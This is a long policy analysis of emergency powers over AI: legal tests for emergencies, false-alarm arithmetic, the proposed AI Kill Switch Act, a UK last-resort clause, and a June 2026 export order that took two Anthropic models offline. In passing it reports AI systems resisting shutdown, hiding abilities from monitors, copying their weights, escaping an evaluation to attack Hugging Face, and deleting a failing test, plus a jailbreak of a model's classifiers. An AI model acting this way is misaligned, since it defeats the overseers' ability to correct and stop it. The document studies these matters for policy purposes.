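| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 15 | "threatening the life of the nation" | Only if imminent | Suspending some rights |
| PREP Act (US, 2005) | "credible risk" of a future emergency | Yes | Protection from lawsuits over vaccines, drugs and tests |
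| Emergency use authorization (US, 2004) | "significant potential" for an emergency | Yes | Use of unapproved medical products |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | "extraordinary event" | Partly | Non-binding advice to governments |

The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. Under the U.S. Code (2009), the president "is authorized to declare such national emergency" and must then notify Congress and publish the declaration. According to the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*, this leaves him "near-total discretion". Among the 137 emergency powers, Goitein lists powers to shut down or take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval, and control domestic transport.

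The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), one of the laws that a declaration can activate, does have a test. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". A Chinese model might meet that test, but a model trained in Texas by an American company would not obviously meet it. To use IEEPA against an American developer, a president would have to identify a foreign source of the threat, such as spies stealing the model's weights. Most of IEEPA's powers also apply only to property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest.

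Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is much stricter. Ministers can use it only if an emergency has begun or is about to, the need to act is urgent, and they have grounds for thinking that existing law would be too slow or too weak. Qualifying harms include loss of life and disruption to money, energy, communications or health services, so a large AI-run cyberattack would easily qualify once it had started. Emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even with approval, although ministers can make new ones. The government did not use the Act even for Covid-19, relying instead on a 1984 public health law and the Coronavirus Act.

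Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government suspend some rights "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The best-known reading of those words comes from a case about Greece, where army officers seized power in April 1967 and claimed that they had acted to stop a communist takeover. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints under the convention, held that an emergency must be "actual or imminent", affect the whole nation, threaten the organised life of the community and be too serious for normal measures. The Commission did not find that a communist takeover had been imminent. Greece left the Council of Europe rather than face suspension, and the dictatorship lasted until 1974.

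Later judges loosened the test. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain declared an emergency so that it could hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, although it knew of no specific attack about to happen. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2009 that there had been an emergency. It held that governments do not have to "wait for disaster to strike before taking measures to deal with it", and that its case law had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary. It still ruled against the detentions, as Britain's highest court had in 2004, because they were disproportionate and applied only to foreigners. Britain had ended the emergency in March 2005, four months before suicide bombers killed 52 people in London.

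A European government could use that ruling to defend declaring an AI emergency without identifying a specific disaster. It would still have to show that each measure was necessary, which judges might find easier to check than the size of the danger.

American health laws have the loosest tests, apart from the National Emergencies Act. Under the PREP Act, which protects the makers of medical products from most lawsuits, the health secretary can act on a credible risk that a disease "may in the future" cause an emergency. Emergency use authorization lets the FDA allow an unapproved drug, vaccine or test when the government finds a significant potential for an emergency. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a test of middling strictness. It requires an actual event, but the event need only threaten to spread between countries. Since 2025 its rules have also covered diseases at high risk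 of becoming pandemics.

The laws that allow early action mostly grant mild powers. If a health secretary misjudges the threat of smallpox, some drug companies get unnecessary protection from lawsuits, and if a WHO director-general makes a similar mistake, countries get unnecessary advice. The laws that let ministers lock people up or rule by regulation require the danger to be close. The National Emergencies Act is an exception, because it combines the loosest test with some very strong powers.

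### Declarations made before the harm

American health secretaries have often issued declarations before an emergency occurred. In October 2008 the secretary issued one for smallpox under the PREP Act, though the WHO had declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The declaration protected companies that make smallpox vaccines and treatments from most lawsuits, and later secretaries kept extending it. Its main drawback is that people injured by one of these products generally cannot sue and have to apply to a federal compensation fund.

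Acting early seems to have worked well against MERS, a dangerous respiratory virus. In May 2013, with cases in the Middle East but none in the United States, the health secretary determined that there was a significant potential for an emergency. The FDA authorised an unapproved test about a week later. When the first American patient fell ill in the spring of 2014, laboratories already had the test.

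The FDA issued the first emergency use authorization in January 2005, after a federal judge had stopped the Pentagon from making soldiers take an anthrax vaccine. The Pentagon had found a significant potential for an anthrax attack on American forces, and the authorization allowed vaccinations to resume, though soldiers could now refuse. It ended a year later. No attack had come, but the Pentagon had been able to continue much of the program the judge had stopped.

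Most climate emergency declarations gave governments no new powers. Darebin, a council in Melbourne, made what is usually called the first one in December 2016, and more than 2,000 public bodies have followed. The British House of Commons declared one on May 1, 2019, by passing a motion that gave ministers no new powers. Eight weeks later Parliament set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, but the government's climate advisers had recommended the target the day after the motion, so it is hard to know how much the declaration mattered. Courts have had little to review because the declarations created few powers to challenge. Most declarations remain in place, but Durham County Council in England dropped its climate emergency in July 2025 and declared a "care emergency" instead.

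Campaigners in the United States wanted a formal declaration of a national emergency over climate, not just a motion. The declaration would have let President Joe Biden restrict crude oil exports, for example, but he never made one.

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, when the United States was already the world's largest producer of oil and gas. The order relied partly on a prediction that the situation would "dramatically deteriorate" because of the energy needed for "the next generation of technology", which presumably included AI. Goitein counts it among the declarations that Trump used to sidestep Congress. Agencies used the emergency to speed up permits, and the Interior Department cut some environmental reviews from about a year to 14 days. A group of states sued. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending the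 emergency.

The Energy Department also began to order old power plants to stay open. The J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on May 31, 2025, but eight days earlier Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to keep running for 90 days. He cited the national emergency but did not need it, because the Federal Power Act of 1935 allows such orders when there is a "sudden increase in the demand" for electricity or a shortage of it. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the order in court. Wright renewed it every 90 days, which kept the plant open into 2026. Keeping it open had cost its owner about $80 million by the end of September 2025. Officials can justify a new order every season by predicting a shortage in the next one, so this kind of anticipatory emergency has no obvious end.

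Trump's tariffs produced the most important court ruling. In April 2025 he declared trade deficits an emergency under IEEPA and put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The United States had run a trade deficit every year since 1976, so the threat was hardly unusual. Two lower courts ruled against him within weeks, but the judges paused their decisions during the appeals, and the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service 2026). By the time it did, on February 20, 2026, importers had paid more than $130 billion.

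In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. It did not decide whether the trade deficits were a real emergency, a question the government had argued no court could decide. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others in the majority also rejected the idea that judges should read emergency laws generously. Roberts repeated a warning from a 1952 case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the law's words was enough to decide the case, so his broader point did not have a majority.

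A developer challenging an AI emergency order would probably also have to argue that the law does not allow that particular order, because an American court is unlikely to rule that the emergency is imaginary. The developer could lose months of business before it won. The ruling also leaves the president with strong powers. In a dissent quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that nobody disputed the president's power to impose "quotas or even total embargoes" in a declared emergency. A president might well be able to ban a foreign AI model under IEEPA even though he could not tax it.

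Some lawyers want more emergency measures outside national security. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, writing on the law blog Notice & Comment, defend them in stable democracies where courts actively review each measure and it expires on a set date. That is a reasonable standard for an AI emergency, but court review can be a weak check in practice. Courts reviewed the tariffs, and the government still collected them for ten months.

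### How often a warning would be wrong

Declaring an emergency before any harm depends on a warning, and when the danger is rare, most warnings are wrong even if the test behind them is good. Suppose real danger from AI is present in 1 month out of 100, and a warning fires in 90% of the dangerous months and 5% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 months, the 100 dangerous ones would produce 90 warnings and the 9,900 safe ones would produce 495. So 90 of the 585 warnings, or about 15%, would be real.

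Let *B* be the loss that a declaration averts when the danger is real, and *F* the cost of declaring an emergency when it is not. Declaring one after every warning pays only if 90 × *B* is greater than 495 × *F*, which means

*B* > 5.5 × *F*.

If a false alarm costs $20 billion because hospitals and banks lose their best models for a month, an emergency declaration has to avert more than $110 billion in harm when the danger is real. Better tests reduce that amount. If warnings occurred in only 1% of safe months, nearly half of all warnings would be real, and the harm averted would have to be only 1.1 times the cost of a false alarm.

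A catastrophe would outweigh all of this. Suppose a declaration would prevent a loss of $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. *B* is then 5,000 times *F*, so declaring an emergency is worthwhile after a warning, and also without one. In a month picked at random, the odds against danger are 99 to 1, so a declaration is worthwhile if *B* is more than 99 times *F*, or about $2 trillion. The government should therefore declare an emergency every month, whether or not the detector gives a warning. This would be true even if only 1 month in 4,000 were dangerous.

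This argument proves too much, because similar arithmetic would support a permanent emergency over nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, and perhaps over solar storms. It can also support the opposite policy. A permanent emergency might end in dictatorship, or block an AI-designed vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, and someone who values those losses at $100 trillion will get a very large *F*. The answer then depends on whether the emergency is more likely to prevent a catastrophe or to cause one. Both probabilities are tiny, and nobody can estimate either with any confidence.

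The words "imminent" and "unusual" in the legal tests mean that the danger must be much greater now than it normally is, however large the possible loss. A constant risk of 1 in 100 a month would therefore not justify an emergency, though it would be an excellent reason to pass a law. A jump from 1 in 100 to 1 in 6, roughly the increase implied by the warning in the example, might justify one.

The calculation also assumes that people respond to the sixth alarm as they did to the first. With these numbers, a real warning comes about once in nine years, after five or six false ones on average. Suppose a tenth of the engineers and managers who still obey such orders stop obeying after each false alarm. After five false alarms, about 59% would still obey. If the declaration then averted only 59% of the loss, the full loss would have to be about 9 times *F* instead of 5.5.

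Tornado warnings provide some evidence for this effect. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms, and the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. Other researchers have found a weaker effect or none. But a false tornado warning takes only a few minutes of people's time, and a hospital that lost its software for a month over a false AI alarm would probably remember it for longer.

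### Sanders's speech and the charge of crying wolf

Sanders based his argument on the size of the possible loss when he called AI a national emergency on December 2, 2026. He told the Senate that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades.

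He also argued that the harm had started. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists his examples. Outages had recently disrupted air travel, banking and email, and a classified communications system used by the National Security Agency had failed for several days. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In September the Australian prime minister had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system, which Sanders called the first known breach of a sovereign government by a rogue AI system.

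The Australian breach is the most relevant of these examples, because in Sanders's account an AI system acted against its developer's wishes. The outages are the weakest, because an outage can have many causes and, Giella reports, the Trump administration denied that these were major coordinated cyberattacks. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) paraphrases Sanders as saying only that such incidents "could mark" the start of catastrophic breakdowns.

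Sanders's case is strongest if "emergency" is taken as a request that Congress make AI its top priority. If his speech was a false alarm, it took up only part of an afternoon in the Senate. He said that a state health department would shut a restaurant whose food was making customers sick, and inspectors do that with ordinary delegated powers. The AI companies have also accepted that they should stop under some conditions. In an August 2026 letter, Sanders's Senate office reminded them of their promises, including Meta's that "we will stop development" if a model reached a critical level of risk that Meta could not reduce.

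The pause in his bill would cost much more if he is wrong. The restaurant comparison is also less helpful than it looks, because inspectors usually close a kitchen after finding rats or sick customers, and Sanders wants to act before anything equivalent has happened. He also mentioned that 81% of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. That is a good argument for the bill but a poor one for declaring an emergency, because a proposal with so much public support should have a fair chance of passing in the ordinary way. Gioino notes that Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health and labour committee next year, so he will be able to hold hearings on the bill.

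The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that calling AI an emergency now could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real emergency came later. It listed past fears that had come to nothing, such as the Y2K computer bug and OpenAI's GPT-2, a model the company at first declined to release in full in 2019 because people might misuse it. It also quoted Thierer, who compared excessive caution to telling ship captains never to leave port. AI already helps people respond to natural disasters, spot hazards at worksites and find cooling towers that may harbour Legionnaires' disease, and a pause would hold back uses that nobody has thought of yet.

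Cato is right that *F* includes benefits people never see, which is also the best reason to doubt the $20 billion in the example. Its historical examples are less convincing. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing Y2K bugs before 2000, so the quiet New Year may show that the warning was useful. A false alarm and a successful prevention look the same afterwards, so it is very hard to measure how often warnings about AI are wrong. GPT-2 is a better example, since the full model came out later in 2019 and did no great harm.

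The charge of crying wolf applies more to formal declarations than to a senator's speech. Nobody had to switch anything off on December 2, so the day didn't teach people to ignore orders. But speeches can make a declaration easier to accept. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, also published by Cato, worries that fear of AI catastrophe will make officials treat emergency powers as normal before there is any emergency. He adds that some state laws define a disaster very broadly, so a governor might not need a new law to act.

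Cato accepts that a real AI emergency is possible and gives a widespread cyberattack as an example. Such an attack would do some damage before officials could see it, but engineers could still disconnect machines and restore backups. There would be no such remedy for a released pathogen.

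## Proposed powers to shut down AI systems

Shutting down an AI system during an attack requires a developer that can switch it off, and may require someone with the authority to order the shutdown. No American law written for AI guarantees either. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would provide both. British MPs had proposed a similar power two months earlier.

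### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The act would apply only if the company also offers the system to outsiders, through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

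Because the first test is based on cost, whether a model meets it depends on the price of computing. If cloud computing became half as expensive, a model that had cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million and no longer qualify, however dangerous it was. But the homeland security secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, and could consider a model's capabilities or anything else that seemed relevant. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the government raise its threshold but not lower it. Yearly updates are a good way to keep the rules current, but they would also let the department largely decide whom its own emergency power applies to.

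Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from responding, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is very slow for an emergency bill. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, and California's SB 53 allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

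The secretary could give an emergency order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
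- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

Only the third kind requires any harm. The fourth, read literally, could include a coding assistant that deletes a test it cannot pass, since nobody intended it to do that. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a company ordered to shut down a whole model over a deleted test would probably win in court, but it would have to obey the order first.

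The secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secretary would also consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto an order.

Suppose an order reached a company at noon on March 1. The company would have until noon on March 3 to petition the secretary to reconsider, but the petition would not suspend the order. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order if it filed by April 30. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

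Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in each case after a hearing. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. But the attorney general could also sue, and defying a court order is riskier than paying a fine.

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would last until the homeland security secretary lifted it, a court struck it down or Congress intervened. Orders under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would lapse after a set period unless renewed or replaced. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no procedure for a company to ask to restart, even if it fixed the fault within a week. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require written reasons for the company. A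 sunset clause and a reporting deadline would be easy to add.

Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Broadband Breakfast reports. Otherwise, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it. Their position is improving, since House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on November 18 and Moran co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety. But the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. That month, the committee promoted four other bills on AI and cybersecurity that Republicans had introduced. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, one would create a board to investigate major incidents, without enforcement power.

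### Waiting for an incident

Under P3, a power that officials can use only after an incident may come too late. The AI Kill Switch Act handles this problem better than it first appears to, because most of its triggers are warning signs. If a model resisted a shutdown, the department could order its developer to take it offline the next day, before anyone was hurt. This works for loss of control as long as the first sign comes well before the catastrophe and somebody notices it. The trigger for concealment has an obvious weakness, since officials would have no reason to act if a model hid something successfully.

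The bill is much weaker on mass-casualty misuse. A terrorist could persuade a model to help design a pathogen without the model resisting a shutdown or hiding anything. The department could argue that the model had acted against its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", one of the bill's examples of loss of control, but officials would first have to learn about the conversation. Otherwise they could not act until ten people had died, by which time the pathogen would be spreading.

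Some supporters describe a broader power than the bill contains. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill allows an order only when there is an incident. It mentions credible risk only in the graduated measures that the secretary must consider requiring companies to have ready.

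A review before release would fit P3 better. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, and it is before two House committees. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a powerful model for cyber and weapons risks, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company loses if its petition goes unanswered.

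### The Hugging Face attack as a test

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They presented it as a response to the attack, but it is unclear whether the bill would have covered such an attack.

The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI sells access to Sol, so the bill would almost certainly cover the company, but it is less certain whether it would cover the unreleased model. The bill defines the covered technology by cost alone, so it may cover every expensive model that a covered company has built. But a company is covered only if it offers "such technology" to third parties, and Broadband Breakfast interprets the bill as limited to systems on offer. A developer that kept all its models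 in-house would not be covered.

The exclusion of testing is a bigger problem. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) OpenAI has said that the attack happened during an internal evaluation, so its lawyers could argue that the bill did not apply. The department could reply that the models broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face's live systems, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The bill describes red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which Hugging Face's servers were not. The department probably has the better argument, but a judge might disagree because the bill does not define "other structured testing".

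This uncertainty matters most for reporting, because each company would decide whether it had an incident to report. A company that believed the exclusion applied could report nothing, and officials cannot shut down a model they have not heard about. Even if OpenAI had accepted that the bill applied, it could have waited until early August to tell the department about an attack that was already over.

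The exclusion is reasonable because companies would have an incentive to test less if a bad result could lead to a shutdown. In the same press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill by citing controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The exclusion protects such results. Congress could keep this protection and still cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face by ending the exclusion whenever a system affects anything outside the test.

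### Britain's last-resort powers

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates British rules on the security of essential services. Eleven other MPs, ten from three parties and one independent, sponsored the new clause, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). The table compares it with the two American proposals.

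| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Sobel's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | AI helps to compromise a network, which poses a "catastrophic risk" |
| Who gives the order | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | A secretary of state |
| Main target | The AI company | The developer | Data centres and the AI systems they use |
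| Report to the legislature | No deadline | Within 3 days | Within 7 days, then a debate |
| End of the order | None set | 45 days, or 90 if final, renewable | None set, but operators must complete a review before reopening |

Sobel's trigger falls between the two American ones. Something must already have gone wrong with a computer network, but the minister needs only "reasonable grounds" to believe that the problem is reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption, serious damage to national security or mass harm. The clause also covers people who use AI for an attack. It would not help with an engineered pathogen, because that need not involve a compromised network. TechRound reports that Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote that the power would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence in Britain. But the clause mentions superintelligence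 only as a subject for ministers' six-monthly reports to Parliament.

A practical advantage of giving orders to data centres is that a minister could have the computers running a model switched off, whoever had built it. This would apply to a model that had copied itself to rented computers in Slough, or to one with published weights. Under the American bill, the department could order a developer to shut down its own service, but it generally couldn't order a company renting out computers to switch them off. However, closing a data centre also cuts off its other customers, which might include a bank.

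Sobel's clause would also require operators to have secure channels to the government and hold regular exercises, so that staff could receive an order safely and carry it out, rather than rely on a 2 a.m. call from someone claiming to be an official. An operator could ask the High Court for relief if ministers took enforcement action against it, and the court could award compensation, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not mention. However, the clause would only let ministers create these powers by regulation, so they would have no power to shut down a system until they wrote the rules.

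The House of Commons debated the clause on June 16, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but did not add it to the bill. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). His version extends the clause to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and adds prison terms of up to two years. It also renumbers the clause without correcting the cross-references, so the provision on the right to written notice now refers to the subsection on prison terms. In mid-August the revised clause was awaiting debate in Grand Committee, where a single objection can block an amendment.

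The bill already gives ministers a separate power to issue directions for national security, which might cover some AI emergencies with less publicity. In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise directions the government had redacted. The minister said yes, but Spencer was still pursuing the point two weeks later, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) shows.

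### China's emergency plans

China has official guidance on AI emergencies, though it deals mainly with smaller ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services that set out ten types of incident and four levels of severity, with steps for prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The types include data leaks and banned content, and severity depends on the importance of the service, the business losses and the harm to society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

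The guidelines are not binding. China's main binding control comes before release, when developers must register public chatbots that could influence opinion and pass a security assessment. If a chatbot produces illegal content, the provider must stop it immediately and correct the fault, for example by retraining the model, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). A government that controls release has less need for a separate kill switch. But the assessment covers, among other things, whether a model upholds "core socialist values", and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures. A government can therefore regularly use a power to stop models quickly for censorship while doing little about catastrophe.

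Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require developers to test for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to precautions for each one. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. The AI Kill Switch Act is worth having, but like a fire escape, it mostly helps in an emergency and does not make one less likely.

### Hospitals, open weights and the official with the switch

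The least controversial part of these proposals is the requirement that companies be able to turn their systems off. Senator Kennedy, who did not want the government to control the switch, also proposed this requirement. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down, but that does not show support for letting the secretary order a shutdown. The best argument for that power is that a developer loses money and customers every hour its model is offline, which gives it a reason to doubt its own warnings of danger. An official doesn't have that financial incentive but may have other reasons to doubt a warning.

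The official also won't suffer the harm that a shutdown causes to people who depend on the model. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, by Michelle Lopes Maldonado, reports that British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using one of the two Anthropic models when the June export order took it offline. The AI Kill Switch Act tells the secretary to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but its section on emergency orders requires only that the orders be proportionate. In the earlier example, a shutdown costing $1 billion was worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe was above about 0.1%. If hospitals and banks could switch to an older version and avoid nine-tenths of the cost, the threshold would fall to about 0.01%. The secretary must consider requiring such fallbacks, but the Act doesn't make them mandatory.

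Maldonado, who supports a clear statute, would use narrower remedies first. The government would confidentially tell the company about a flaw, set a deadline for fixing it, and escalate only if the company missed the deadline. This makes sense for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards, but much less sense for a model that is already copying itself.

She also points out that a switch works fully only on models that the developer hosts. She would therefore have any required evaluation of open models take place before publication, and foreign models may be beyond American law. If an equally capable open model is available, shutting down the American one doesn't improve security and sends users to a model that no American authority can patch. This objection is strong when the danger is what people can do with the model, but weaker for loss of control, where one particular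 system is misbehaving and similar models elsewhere are no reason to leave it running.

The objection about abuse is harder to answer. The American bill would let the secretary order a company to suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the secretary had identified as posing a risk, even a risk of breaking the company's own terms of service. The department would first need a covered incident, but the loss-of-control definition is loose enough that it could find one fairly easily. The company could petition, but the bill gives the user no appeal. Judges could suspend an unlawful order quickly, but they sometimes let one stand for months, as in the tariff cases. Narrowing the fourth trigger to the bill's own examples and deleting the words about terms of service would remove much of the risk of abuse without slowing a real emergency order.

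Attackers could also exploit a shutdown switch. During the Commons debate, the MP who chairs Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which might have let someone disable their public transport. Similarly, an attacker who could forge a shutdown order could cut off every hospital that used the model.

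CISA would have to guard against that, and to tell a dangerous model from a faulty one within hours. One of the four Republican bills would pilot a scheme to bring AI specialists into the agency from national laboratories, universities and companies. Senate appropriators have also proposed more money for CISA and protection for its staffing. P4 probably depends more on these measures than on the wording of the emergency power, because an agency without the staff to read a model's logs would have to rely on the company it was about to shut down.

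## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the order on June 30. This is the fullest example so far of the executive branch acting quickly against a frontier model already in use, so it is the best available test of P4.

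### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending computer networks. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to block requests that look like hacking.

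Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, found a jailbreak for Fable and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, according to Fortune (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

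On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic refused. The Decoder reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that Anthropic had shut the models down by 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and said the requirement would last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

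Two weeks later, on June 26, he let a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Fable returned on July 1, the day after he lifted the order.

### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which civilian goods and technologies with military uses need an export licence. It can impose new controls by publishing a rule for the whole industry, or by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter's requirement applies at once, without public notice, a hearing or published reasons.

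The bureau has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. A letter might require a chip maker to get a licence before shipping a particular product to a particular Chinese customer. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered foreigners everywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this breadth unprecedented.

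Under secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter did not go through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve "is informed" letters. The 2018 export control law also exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the act's provisions on court review. The bureau used delegated authority without a declared emergency, but that authority had fewer safeguards than the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

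Officials probably chose export law because they had no better legal option. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that they wanted the models taken offline for everyone, since they first asked for a voluntary withdrawal that would have covered Americans too. He finds no American law that clearly allows the government to order this at short notice. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) was a poor fit because it requires a foreign threat, and the government has no power to recall AI software as it can some other products.

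Export law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, which is a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. The order cut off a French engineer protecting a hospital but did not cover a criminal with an American passport. European politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at them. Christakis thinks it was not aimed at Europe, because Americans lost the models too, but agrees that Europe depends on decisions made in Washington.

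### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 law that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the regulation an odd choice, because the order also covered users in friendly countries and Lutnick did not explain which military uses he feared.

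It is harder to say what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. When a user in Toronto asks Fable a question, her text travels to a server, the model runs there, and an answer comes back without the model's weights leaving the server.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, set out three possible answers in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), published three days after the order.

- The weights. Export law fits these best, since they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw.
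- Dangerous answers. The law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. This could justify blocking some answers, but a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters did not work.
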